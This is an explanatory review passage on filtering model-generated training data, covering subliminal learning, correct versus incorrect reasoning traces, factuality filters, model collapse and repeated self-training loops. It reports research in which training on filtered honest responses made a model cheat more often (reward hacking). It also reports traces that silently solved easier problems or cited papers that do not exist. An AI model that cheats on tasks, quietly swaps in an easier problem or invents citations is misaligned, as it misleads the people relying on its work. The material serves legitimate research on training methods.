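Researchers have found subliminal learning in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's parameters. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If this explanation is right, the fine-tuning method matters as well as the generator.

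Training on filtered responses can also increase a behavior that the validator does check for. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner gave a model a system prompt that encouraged cheating and discarded every response in which it cheated. They then trained the model on the remaining honest responses, without the system prompt. The trained model cheated more often than before, although its training data contained no examples of cheating.

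The researchers attribute this to the reasoning in the accepted responses. The prompt made the model reason about cheating more than usual, even when it solved the task honestly, and the filter checked only the outcome. Training on these responses without the prompt taught the model to reason that way by default.

Some pipelines generate data with one prompt and save it with another. STaR does this when it removes the hint from its training examples, and so do pipelines that add steering instructions only during generation. An output from such a pipeline can pass the filter but may still reflect an instruction that is missing from the saved prompt.

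Azarbal and colleagues later used the same effect in reverse, in a method called recontextualization. They generated responses with prompts that discouraged bad behavior, then trained models on those responses paired with prompts that permitted it. The trained models became less likely to exploit flaws in their training signal. A developer who changes prompts between generation and training should therefore test the trained model for the behavior that the generation prompt encouraged, even if the filter removed every visible case of it.

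## Whether filtered data trains better models

Filtering requires extra attempts and loses hard items, so it should produce a better model. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether it does by training models on answers that pipelines normally discard. Removing wrong answers made little difference for long mathematical solutions from capable teachers (the models that write the training data). It helped much more with factual writing and with puzzles that need an exact result.

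### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose a pipeline generates 60,000 answers and a filter accepts half of them. A developer could train on the 30,000 accepted answers, on a random 30,000, or on all 60,000. Comparing the accepted answers with the random ones shows whether the filter selects better examples, because both sets are the same size and come from the same generation run. Comparing the accepted answers with the full set shows whether filtering is worthwhile once the answers exist, although training on the full set takes twice as much computing. A model trained on the accepted answers can outperform one trained on the random set but still do worse than one trained on the full set, if the additional data helps more than the filtering does.

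The filter also changes which items the model is trained on. In the three-type example at K = 1, hard items fall from a third of the unfiltered answers to 2 percent of the accepted ones. A model trained on the accepted answers might do worse because they contain few hard items, even if removing wrong answers helped. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can pick one correct and one incorrect answer to each item. This leaves out items the teacher always or never solves.

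Several studies compare training on only correct answers with training on only incorrect ones. This comparison overstates the effect of filtering, because an unfiltered set already contains correct answers. If the harm grows in proportion to the share of wrong answers, filtering a pool in which a share p is correct gains only 1 − p times the performance difference between models trained on the two sets. The sets also differ in difficulty, because correct answers come mostly from easy items and incorrect ones mostly from hard items.

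### Random selection against answer filters

The researchers behind *OpenThoughts* trained models on all three kinds of set. For each subject, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and cut what remained to 31,600. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result. One baseline used a random 31,600 answers, and another used all 63,200. These are average scores for some of the filters on the math data:

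| Selection | Answers | Math benchmarks | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 63,200 | 65.6% | 41.9% |
| Random half | 31,600 | 64.8% | 41.6% |
| Shortest answers | 31,600 | 63.7% | 41.1% |
| Non-English answers removed | 31,600 | 63.1% | 41.1% |
| Verified by a GPT model | 31,600 | 61.4% | 40.0% |
| Long paragraphs removed | 31,600 | 64.5% | 38.0% |

Random selection beat every filter, but the math scores have standard errors of about one point, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the result of verification by a GPT model, which scored 3.4 points below random selection on math, more than twice the standard error of the difference. The GPT model may have removed too many hard problems, which is how the Llama 3 team explained a similar drop after strict filtering.

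Other filters did better for code and science, but the best filter in each domain did not check correctness. For code, it was a simple text classifier trained to distinguish DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's. It favored programs presented in the style of a strong reasoning model, whether or not they worked. For science, the best filter kept the eight longest of the 16 answers the pipeline drew for each question, so every question stayed in the dataset and only the mix of answers changed.

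In all three subjects, training on every answer worked about as well as using the best filter, so the researchers dropped answer filtering from their final pipeline. An earlier version of their data had excluded math and code answers that failed verification.

Choosing the questions mattered more. Keeping those that a model rated as difficult, or that drew the longest responses, improved results over random questions by 4 percent for math and 6 percent for code. Unlike a correctness filter, which favors easy questions, this selection favors hard ones. Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B as the teacher also raised the math score from 64.8 to 71.6 percent, although QwQ-32B is the weaker model on average.

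### Training only on wrong solutions

The most direct challenge to correctness filtering comes from Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 competition-style problems, which gave 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect traces (solutions with their reasoning). They then trained four small models on either the correct or the incorrect traces, using two training objectives.

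On five math benchmarks, the models trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. The difference averaged about 0.9 points across eight comparisons and was largest, at 2.5 points, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one comparison, the model trained on incorrect traces scored slightly higher. On tests of science, general knowledge and coding, the averages mostly differed by about a point or less, in both directions.

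Nearly half of the original pool was correct, so by the proportional rule above, filtering it would gain less than half a point at equal size. The comparison between the correct and incorrect sets isn't exact, because the incorrect set was 16 percent larger and its traces must have come disproportionately from the harder of the 3,000 problems that both sets shared. If hard problems make better training material, as the gains from DART-Math suggest, the difficulty of the incorrect set may have offset some of the harm from its errors.

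Adding 2,560 incorrect traces to 512 correct ones raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average from 20.4 to 26.4 percent. The model also trained for six times as many steps on the larger set, so this does not show that incorrect traces are as good as correct ones, but it is a reason to keep them when correct traces are scarce. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

Yu and colleagues also varied the number of problems while keeping the number of generated solutions at roughly 64,000. The sets ranged from 500 problems with 128 solutions each to 16,000 problems with 4 each. After they removed the incorrect solutions, all the sets trained models about equally well. *OpenThoughts* similarly found that, with the total fixed at 31,600 examples, using fewer questions with more answers each made little difference.

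This is consistent with the gains from drawing more solutions to hard problems. Yu and colleagues chose the problems at random and kept every correct solution, so the mix of difficulty stayed about the same. They tested the effect of the number of distinct problems, while DART-Math changed the balance between easy and hard ones. Losing many problems at random may therefore do little harm, but a retry limit removes mainly the hard ones.

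### Learning a way of working

Yu and colleagues explain their results with the Behavioral Hypothesis, which is that training on long solutions mainly teaches a model to break a problem into parts, work through them in order and keep going, using knowledge it already has. A solution can demonstrate these behaviors and still contain an error.

One of their examples asks for the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004. Almost everything cancels, which leaves 502. An incorrect trace contains the right pattern and a proper cancellation, but its count starts at 2 instead of 1 and its final answer is 503/2. A student can learn the method from this trace about as well as from a correct one.

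Qwen3-4B-Base improved on its training problems by 21.5 points after training on incorrect traces, compared with 23.3 points for correct ones. This suggests that the model was not memorizing the content, because memorizing wrong answers should have made it do badly on those problems. In another test, two larger models were trained only on problems they already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. Their gains were close to those from 3,000 random problems, although they had few new answers to learn.

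The benchmark scores also fit this account. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered 6.9 percent of questions correctly in a single attempt and 50.5 percent at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct traces raised single-attempt accuracy to 26.5 percent, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose only to 57.5 percent. Training therefore mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

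The student models in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and many of the wrong traces were nearly right. Yu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that their conclusion applies best to local mistakes, not to reasoning that has broken down completely.

### Tasks where correct answers matter more

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared correct and incorrect traces on four tasks and got different results for each. The tasks were grade-school math (GSM8K), competition math (MATH), short programs (MBPP) and the number puzzle mentioned earlier (Countdown). They drew 64 solutions per problem from Gemma-2-27B-IT and, where possible, used one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem to build two sets of equal size. The table shows the best test accuracy that the small student Gemma-2-2B reached during training.

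| Task | Human-written solutions | Incorrect traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | – | 16% | 36% |

Student models trained on incorrect traces beat those trained on human solutions on every task that had human solutions. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the wording, because model-written text is easier for students to predict. When they had the teacher model paraphrase the human solutions without changing the content, accuracy on MATH rose from 17 to 20 percent. Replacing failed items with human solutions may therefore help less than expected unless the pipeline also rewrites those solutions.

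The small lead for incorrect traces on GSM8K is weak evidence against filtering. The teacher produced a wrong solution to only 594 of the roughly 7,500 problems, so the incorrect set covers only problems the teacher sometimes gets wrong. The 594 correct traces are a random sample from a much larger group, which must include many easier problems.

For code, training on correct programs gave the highest scores, by 2 to 6 points. The test had only 200 tasks, so a 2-point lead is four tasks, but the direction was the same for all three students. Unlike a written math solution, a program is itself the final output, so a student that copies a typical bug will fail the tests. The same should be true of tool use, where one wrong argument can make a call fail, though none of these experiments trained on tool calls alone.

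The effect is by far the largest on Countdown, where correct traces roughly doubled the accuracy of all three students. The sets were also large, with 7,131 traces each. Before training, the students solved no Countdown puzzles unless they saw worked examples, so they had little existing skill to organize. Wrong traces also never show a search that reaches its target, which is what the student needs to learn.

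### Two comparisons that test something else

*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for unfiltered data, but from a weaker comparison. The method trains reasoning models to use fewer words on easy problems. Training on 1,000 of the model's own traces gave 50.0 percent accuracy on one set of competition problems and 53.3 percent on another. Training on only the 421 traces with correct answers gave 43.3 and 33.3 percent.

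Each test had 30 problems, so the gaps are two problems on one test and six on the other. The unfiltered set was also more than twice as large, and the study did not include a random set of 421 traces, which would show how much of the difference comes from size. On the first test, both versions did worse than the model before training, which scored 73.3 percent but used about three times as many tokens.

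Fan and colleagues attribute the result mainly to lost variety. The filter removed many long, exploratory attempts at hard problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. Retry loops cause this kind of loss, so the explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of lost variety from the effect of having fewer examples.

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared two training sets of equal size with the same questions. They used rules to write a short trace for each question, naming the question type and the relevant fact in a passage. Both were right in one set and wrong in the other. Every example in both sets ended in the correct answer, so the experiment tests filtering on reasoning steps rather than on answers.

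| Questions about | Student | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping events (CoTemp) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Overlapping events (CoTemp) | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Overlapping events (CoTemp) | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Web passages (MARCO) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Web passages (MARCO) | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
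| Short stories (bAbI) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Short stories (bAbI) | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Student models did better when trained on correct traces in four of the seven comparisons and when trained on incorrect traces in three. But in five of the seven, students trained on only questions and answers did better than those also trained on correct traces. The students therefore did not need the traces on most of these tasks, which makes it less surprising that errors in the traces did little harm. The results are weaker evidence about problems that a model can't solve without intermediate steps.

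Checking the steps still matters if people will read them. Bhambri and colleagues found that students trained on incorrect traces usually gave much less accurate traces, even when their final answers were right. Answer accuracy alone would not reveal this problem, as with the medical students who gave correct answers with faulty steps.

### Filtering facts

The clearest case for filtering comes from factual writing. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) had models with about 7 billion parameters write biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. The researchers split each text into individual claims, removed the ones that failed a filter, and merged the rest into a new text. They then trained the same model on the filtered texts and tested it on new subjects.

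One filter kept claims that a Wikipedia article supported. The other used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. The study describes this as filtering by what the model believes. A random filter kept the same number of claims from each text, so all versions had the same subjects, pool of generated text and number of claims. The table shows the average share of supported claims in the texts that Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote afterwards.

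| Texts | Before training | Random filter | Wikipedia filter | Probe filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 29.6% | 53.4% | 69.5% | 76.6% |
| Plot summaries | 13.6% | 52.1% | 67.5% | 70.9% |
| Medical terms | 34.6% | 41.1% | 60.9% | 68.8% |

Across three models and three kinds of text, the Wikipedia filter beat random selection by 7 to 20 points and the probe beat it by 9 to 28. These effects are many times larger than those in the mathematics experiments. The test also measures what the filter selects for, since a false claim counts against the model wherever it appears, while a mistake on a math benchmark counts only if it changes the final answer.

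The probe did better than the Wikipedia filter even though it let through more unsupported claims. Training on the Wikipedia text itself did worse than either. The study suggests that training a model on facts unfamiliar to it leads it to make claims about unfamiliar things. Two results fit this explanation: the probe's advantage was generally greatest for rarely mentioned subjects, and filtering the Wikipedia text with the probe raised the biography score from 54.9 to 66.9 percent. A good factual filter may therefore need to account for what is familiar to the student as well as what is true.

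The gains came with shorter biographies and more refusals. Before training, a biography from Mistral had about 63 claims, roughly 19 of them supported. After training with the probe filter, it had about 10 or 11, with 8 supported, and the model declined to write 29 percent of the biographies. Most of this change comes from training on short texts, since the random filter had nearly the same effect. The generated training texts were also slightly less diverse than the Wikipedia texts, but according to the study, the difference is too small to explain the results.

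The same checking model supplied the Wikipedia filter, labeled the probe's training data and scored the final texts. It agrees with human labels on 83 percent of biography claims, so some of the measured gain may come from students learning to write claims that this checker tends to accept. Scoring the texts with a different checker would show how much.

### Filtering for a real attempt

For some problems, nobody can check the answers. *RESEARCHMATH-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collects 14,056 research-level problems, most of them unsolved, from papers and lists of open questions. Two open models wrote 220,000 traces for them. Two stronger models then judged a sample of 1,000 traces. One labeled only 3.7 percent correct and the other 4.3 percent, and just 25 traces got that label from both.

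With a pass probability of 0.04 and the validator from the earlier example (t = 0.95, f = 0.05), a correctness filter would discard nearly all the traces here, and more than half of those it accepted would still be wrong.

Son and colleagues therefore filtered on behavior. They read 100 traces and found that 25 contained no real attempt. Of these, 21 contained a list of references and a statement that the problem was open, and 4 contained a solution to an easier problem, with no mention of the change. Many traces also cited papers that do not appear to exist. In a test, a new prompt that required a committed attempt reduced non-attempts from 22 to 0 percent and made-up citations from 38 to 7 percent. The researchers then removed traces with phrases typical of giving up, unsupported claims and citations.

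Training on 77,000 of the resulting traces raised the scores of three small models by an average of 4.0 points on five math benchmarks. Of two existing data sets with far more correct answers, matched for total tokens, one raised scores by 3.8 points and the other by almost nothing. On the graduate and research-level tests, the new data added 2.1 points and the others added nothing. These results show that data with very few correct answers can be useful for training, but they don't isolate the effect of filtering, because the sets also differ in their problems and teachers.

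The behavior filter has less support. In an early experiment, Qwen3-4B trained on unfiltered traces produced degenerate text and hallucinations, and the researchers suspect that non-attempts and invented citations contributed. They changed the prompt as well as adding the filter, so either change could explain the improvement. The Behavioral Hypothesis does support removing such traces, because a student that learns how to work from its examples will also learn to give up from them.

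### What separates the two sets of results

The severity of the errors in discarded answers matters more than the number of those answers. Chandra and colleagues tested this by mixing correct solutions to MATH problems with completely flawed ones, in which the teacher had invented formulas and used false lemmas. Gemma-2-2B's best accuracy was 23 percent with no flawed solutions, 18 percent when they made up a quarter of the data, 14 percent at half, and 8 percent when all were flawed, below the 12 percent it had scored before training. Training on ordinary wrong answers gave 19 percent, about the same as the mixture with a quarter flawed.

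Checking answers separates sound from unsound reasoning poorly, which limits how much filtering by answer can improve the training data. Chandra and colleagues read ten Gemma traces with wrong answers and ten with correct answers. They found only minor problems in six of the traces with wrong answers and fundamental flaws in four of those with correct answers. The sample is tiny, but if it is typical, filtering by answer would barely change the share of traces worth learning from. Filtering can help more when the check covers the whole output, as a factual filter on every claim does, or when an answer is very unlikely to be right by accident, as in Countdown.

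The teacher's strength probably matters for the same reason. A strong teacher's failed solutions to moderately hard problems often contain a single error, while a weak teacher's can be wrong throughout. The generators in the factuality study were weak in this sense, since most of their claims were unsupported before training. The student's prior knowledge matters too, because a student that already has the relevant knowledge can benefit from a flawed demonstration, while one learning a new procedure may copy the flaw.

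Filtering helps only if the gain from better answers exceeds the loss from training on fewer of them. In the OpenThoughts math experiment, doubling a random set from 31,600 to 63,200 answers added only 0.8 points, so a filter that discards half of a large pool needs to gain only about that much to make up for the lost data. When only a few hundred traces are correct, discarding the rest could lower the score by several points. A developer can measure both the gain from selection and the loss from having less data with small training runs on the accepted answers, an equal number of random ones, and the full set.

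These results also suggest that when an item reaches the retry limit, a pipeline could keep one of its failed attempts, marked as failed, instead of discarding the item. This would restore the full range of problems, but in the three-type example at K = 3, 94 percent of the hard items would have a wrong solution. For mathematical reasoning from a capable teacher, that might be better than having almost no hard items, although failed attempts at the hardest problems are the least likely to be nearly right. For code and factual text, the evidence favors leaving failed attempts out.

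## Filtering over repeated rounds of training

In a closed loop, a model generates candidates, a validator filters them, and developers train the model on those that pass. The retrained model then generates the next round's candidates. STaR is an early example.

A bias that does little harm in one round can grow over several, because each round starts from a model that has already learned it. How much it grows depends mainly on which outputs the validator tends to accept and whether new information enters the loop.

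### How one round's bias builds up

The judge from earlier that accepts 95 percent of good solutions in one style and 50 percent in another turns an even split into a ratio of 1.9 to 1. If the model learns to reproduce the accepted data exactly, the next round multiplies the ratio by 1.9 again, and after five rounds it is about 25 to 1. In general, if a(y) is the original model's probability of writing candidate y and v(y) is the chance that the validator accepts it, the probability after k rounds is proportional to

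a(y) · v(y)^k

If the validator makes no errors, v(y) is 1 for good candidates and 0 for bad ones. Raising these values to a power doesn't change them, so the first round already produces g, the model's distribution conditioned on passing, and later rounds add only sampling error.

When a validator makes errors, the effect of repeated filtering depends on whether those errors are random or systematic. Suppose the validator accepts 95 percent of correct candidates and 5 percent of wrong ones, and the item is hard, with p = 0.02. If every wrong candidate has the same 5 percent chance of acceptance, the correct share of the accepted data rises from 28 percent after one round to 88 percent after two. But if the validator always accepts the same 5 percent of wrong candidates and the same 95 percent of correct ones, the correct share stays at 28 percent in every later round. The shared mistakes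 of the model judges on MATH-500 suggest that many real errors are systematic.

Losses of hard items compound only if the pipeline draws each round's items from the previous round's accepted data. In the three-type example at K = 3, with constant pass probabilities, four such rounds leave 84 percent easy items, 16 percent medium ones and practically no hard ones. If every round instead starts from the full list and adds to a common pool, each hard item gets up to 12 attempts over the four rounds and has a 22 percent chance of entering the data.

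### Model collapse without a filter

*Model collapse* is the decline of models trained repeatedly on model-generated data. The standard reference is Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Researchers measure the decline in different ways, so the same training loop can collapse by one definition and improve by another. Some compare the new model with the one that generated its data, and some track the variety of its output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares the new model's error with that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data.

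Rare material disappears through sampling. If one output in a thousand is of some rare kind, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37 percent chance of containing none. A model that reproduces the frequencies in that sample will never write that kind again. Chance can also make the rare kind more common for a while, but over enough rounds it will probably vanish.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard mathematical version of model collapse, in which a bell curve stands in for the model. Each round draws n samples from the curve and fits a new curve to them. If each round's samples replace the previous ones, the variance eventually goes to zero and the mean drifts from its original value. If the pipeline keeps all earlier data, including the real data, the expected variance instead levels off, at about 98 percent of its original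 value when n = 100.

### How good the validator must be

A filter can prevent this decline if it is good enough relative to the generator. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out the condition for a task with two possible labels. Let e be the share of generated labels that are wrong, with t and f again the validator's acceptance rates for correct and wrong ones. With unlimited data, a classifier trained on the accepted labels matches the best possible classifier if

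e < t / (t + f)

Above that limit, it learns the exact opposite of the true labels. The inequality means more than half of the accepted labels are correct. Without a filter, t and f are both 1, so the generator can be wrong up to half the time. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, it can be wrong up to 95 percent of the time.

The sudden switch from perfect to useless depends on unlimited data and idealized distributions. In simulations with limited data, performance changed gradually. With a weak validator, about 10,000 selected examples trained a better classifier than larger sets did.

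Feng and colleagues also trained a small transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, counting an answer as correct if it was within 1 percent. It gave a correct answer 20 percent of the time. When it kept 50 candidate answers, at least one was correct for 60 percent of matrices, but the one it ranked highest was correct for only 19 percent, so its ranking wasn't a reliable way to select correct answers.

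A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the generator, which had learned from 200,000 real examples. An error-free validator nearly doubled the accuracy. When the researchers let some wrong answers through at random, the new model trained on 10 million examples beat the generator once the limit t/(t + f) exceeded about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting about 54 percent of wrong answers. Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, but the generator's 20 percent accuracy implies an error rate of 0.80. A lower requirement makes sense here because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, while every error in a two-label task supports the same wrong label.

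Their other experiment used Llama-2-7B to summarize news. They trained the generator on an eighth of the human summaries, had it summarize all the training articles, and trained new models on a selected share of the results. Training on the eighth with the greatest word overlap with the human summaries produced a better model than training on every human summary. Selection by a Llama-3 model, which wrote better summaries than the generator, worked about as well as random selection. The generator's own selection worked better, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a better validator. All these experiments used a single round of selection, so they don't show whether the gains would last over more rounds.

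### Selection by preference

Many validators rank acceptable outputs instead of only rejecting bad ones. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze a loop in which people see N outputs and choose one, as users of image generators do. The chance of choosing an output is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. When N is large, the model's distribution after k rounds is proportional to

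a(y) · e^(k·r(y))

If one output's reward is just 0.5 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 150 over ten rounds. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r. The average therefore stops rising only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. The model then produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in their original proportions.

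For an error-free yes/no validator, every passing output has the highest reward, so this limit is g. Diversity among good outputs disappears only when the selection also ranks them, as when a pipeline keeps the best-scored candidate or the shortest correct one.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory with an image generator for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images and they kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator eventually made almost only airplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. This reward didn't specify a class, but the class proportions still drifted further apart each round because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

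Mixing in real data stopped the drift. With two thirds real images, the classes stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before leveling off. The paper also proves a limit on how far the model can move from the real distribution, but only if the share of real data exceeds (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of outputs people choose among. With four outputs, that is three quarters. Smaller shares may be enough in practice, but perhaps not against sabotage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a loop from hostile selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that people's preferences change along with the model, which would also change the outputs they select.

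Keeping the original data and the data from every later round does not prevent this kind of collapse. Qiao and colleagues prove that if a filter keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance still goes to zero. It falls as a power of the number of rounds, so the decline is fast at first and then slow. They have in mind institutions such as hospitals that compare synthetic records only with those of their own patients. Such a filter would reject realistic records of patients unlike those the hospital treats.

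### Convergence to the validator's beliefs

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a yes/no validator with mistaken beliefs. Their model is a linear regression, y = x·θ* + noise, where θ* is the true set of coefficients. The validator believes that the coefficients lie within a distance r of a center θ_c. That region does contain θ*, but its center may be off. The validator accepts a data point (x, y) if

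|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r·‖x‖ + σ_c

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and σ_c is an allowance for noise. The developer sees only the verdicts. The loop starts with an estimate of θ* from a small set of real data, uses it to generate synthetic data, filters them, and makes a new estimate from the accepted synthetic data alone.

After one round, the expected squared error has three parts. The first is sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of accepted points grows. The second is the variance left over from the first estimate, which the filter reduces by pulling both high and low estimates toward the same center. The third is the bias the filter adds when its center is wrong. A round helps when it reduces variance by more than it adds in bias and sampling noise, which is most likely when real data are scarce and the validator is accurate.

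A simplified example with a single number shows what happens over many rounds. Suppose the true value is 10.0, the first estimate is 9.6, and the validator's center is 10.3. Generated values vary around the current estimate with a standard deviation of 1, and the next estimate is the average of the accepted values. The table gives the estimates, calculated without sampling noise, for a strict validator that accepts values within 1 of its center and a loose one that accepts values within 2.

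| Round | Strict validator | Loose validator |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.60 | 9.60 |
| 1 | 10.10 | 9.78 |
| 2 | 10.24 | 9.91 |
| 3 | 10.28 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 10.30 | 10.25 |
| 20 | 10.30 | 10.30 |

In both loops, the estimate improves at first, passes the true value, and ends at the validator's center. The loop with the strict validator gets there sooner, and its best estimate comes after one round, compared with three for the loose validator. Because the estimate passes the true value on the way, a developer who stops at the right time can get a better estimate than the validator's own.

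Yi and colleagues prove that, in general, each round multiplies the estimate's distance from θ_c by a factor below 1, apart from sampling noise, and that the estimate converges to θ_c if the number of accepted points per round grows without limit. The validator's strictness affects the factor but not the limit. Without a validator the factor is 1, so larger samples can reduce the estimate's drift, but nothing moves it toward the true value. Even an unbiased validator with unlimited samples needs several rounds, because each round removes only part of the error.

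### Experiments with digits and news summaries

To test this on images, Yi and colleagues trained a generator on only 500 handwritten digits from MNIST. Their validator was a classifier that separates real from synthetic images. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the top-scoring 10 percent of images for each digit, which prevented easy digits from dominating the selection, and retrained the generator. Image quality improved quickly and then leveled off. The best Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality fell sharply.

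The improvement depended on the validator's training data. The strongest validator was trained on all 60,000 real images, so the loop passed on information that the generator's 500 images did not contain. With validators trained on fewer images, the gains stopped earlier or reversed. Yi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to the small starting set and partly to the validator, which more often rejected the kinds of digits that the generator generated poorly.

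The text experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, and XSUM, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The model first trained on an eighth of the data. In each of the 15 rounds that followed, it summarized the training articles and then trained on the eighth of its summaries that overlapped most with the human ones. Test scores rose in the early rounds and then stabilized. Without filtering, they fluctuated around the starting score but did not collapse.

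This validator used a human summary for every article, so human information entered the loop in every round. It also used the same measure of word overlap as the final test. Some of the gain may therefore reflect summaries that better suit the measure, as expected if training converges to the validator's preferences.

### When accepted examples teach nothing new

Even a validator with access to the true values can select examples from which a model learns little. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analyze a regression in which the validator accepts a generated answer if it is within δ of the true value. Each answer is the model's prediction plus random noise with standard deviation σ, where σ is analogous to sampling temperature in a language model.

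When σ is large compared with δ, the noise happened to cancel the model's error in most accepted answers, so training on them corrects the model. If fine-tuning updates all the parameters, one round multiplies the squared error inherited from the original model by roughly (δ/σ)⁴, so halving δ cuts what remains of it by a factor of 16. When σ is smaller than δ, the inherited error stays about the same. If δ is also small compared with the model's typical error, the validator mostly accepts answers to questions that the model already answers well.

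More noise also adds variance, so a moderate amount works best. A stricter threshold leaves fewer examples to train on, and this does more harm when fine-tuning updates only some of the parameters and the frozen ones contain errors. In that case, tightening the threshold can first lower the total error and then raise it.

Sheen and Zhou extend the analysis to repeated rounds with full fine-tuning. If δ is small enough relative to σ, each round multiplies the initial squared error by at most (2/9)(δ/σ)⁴, and the sampling error stays bounded however many rounds follow. If δ is large relative to σ, the number of rounds needed to reduce the initial error by a fixed proportion grows at least as fast as (δ/σ)².

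This agrees with Yi and colleagues' finding that strictness affects speed, but here the center is the true value. Yi and colleagues also required the same number of accepted examples in every direction of the data, so their filter could not change the mix of questions. Sheen and Zhou drew questions at random and let the filter change the mix, which is closer to a pipeline that loses hard items.

An experiment tested the predictions on a task that rates how similar two sentences are. A linear model trained on 2,048 human ratings produced noisy ratings for other pairs, and the validator compared these with human ratings. Test error was lowest with an intermediate threshold and an intermediate amount of noise. When every setting used the same number of accepted examples, a strict threshold with intermediate noise did best. Much of the harm from strictness therefore came from having fewer examples.

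### Tail narrowing in mathematical reasoning

Language models that train on their own correct solutions show a similar pattern. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained four models this way on GSM8K. With enough sampled solutions per problem, the models improved most in the first round and stopped improving after the third. With only one or two samples per problem, three of the models ended up worse than they had been after training on the original human solutions.

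Compared with the original data, the accepted solutions came from easier problems, were shorter, and were more predictable, as measured by the probability that Llama3-8B assigned to the text. Ding and colleagues call this loss of rare and difficult material *tail narrowing*. When they added the human solution for every problem that the model had failed, accuracy rose at each number of draws they tested. This suggests that the missing problems contributed to the plateau, although the human-written text may itself have raised accuracy.

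Their remedy, Guided Self-Improvement, gives hints for problems that the model solves less than half the time. It resamples each of these up to eight times with one of four kinds of hint:

- the correct answer, as in STaR
- a complete worked solution
- feedback from a stronger model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, on the failed attempt
- the opening steps of a worked solution, with more steps after further failures

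They compared these hints with brute-force sampling, which draws more candidates for the same difficult problems. The table gives results for Llama3-8B after four rounds. Accuracy is the average on three benchmarks whose training problems were part of the loop.

| Method | Samples drawn | Problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | – | – | 37.3% |
| 8 draws per problem | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
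| Up to 64 extra draws | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Up to 128 extra draws | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| Correct answer | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| Complete solution | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| Feedback | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3% |
| Opening steps | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

The opening steps gave the best accuracy with about a quarter to three eighths of the samples that brute force used. They came first for two of the other three models, and feedback came first for the third. The comparison favors the hints in one respect, because they use worked solutions or a much larger model, while brute force uses only the final answers.

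Showing the complete solution recovered almost every problem but produced a weaker model than showing only the opening steps, which recovered fewer, so coverage alone doesn't explain the ranking. The model skipped steps in its own solution more often when the prompt contained the complete one. The opening steps leave more of the solution for the model to work out, and Ding and colleagues also credit the variety of starting points.

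### A filter that selects for variety

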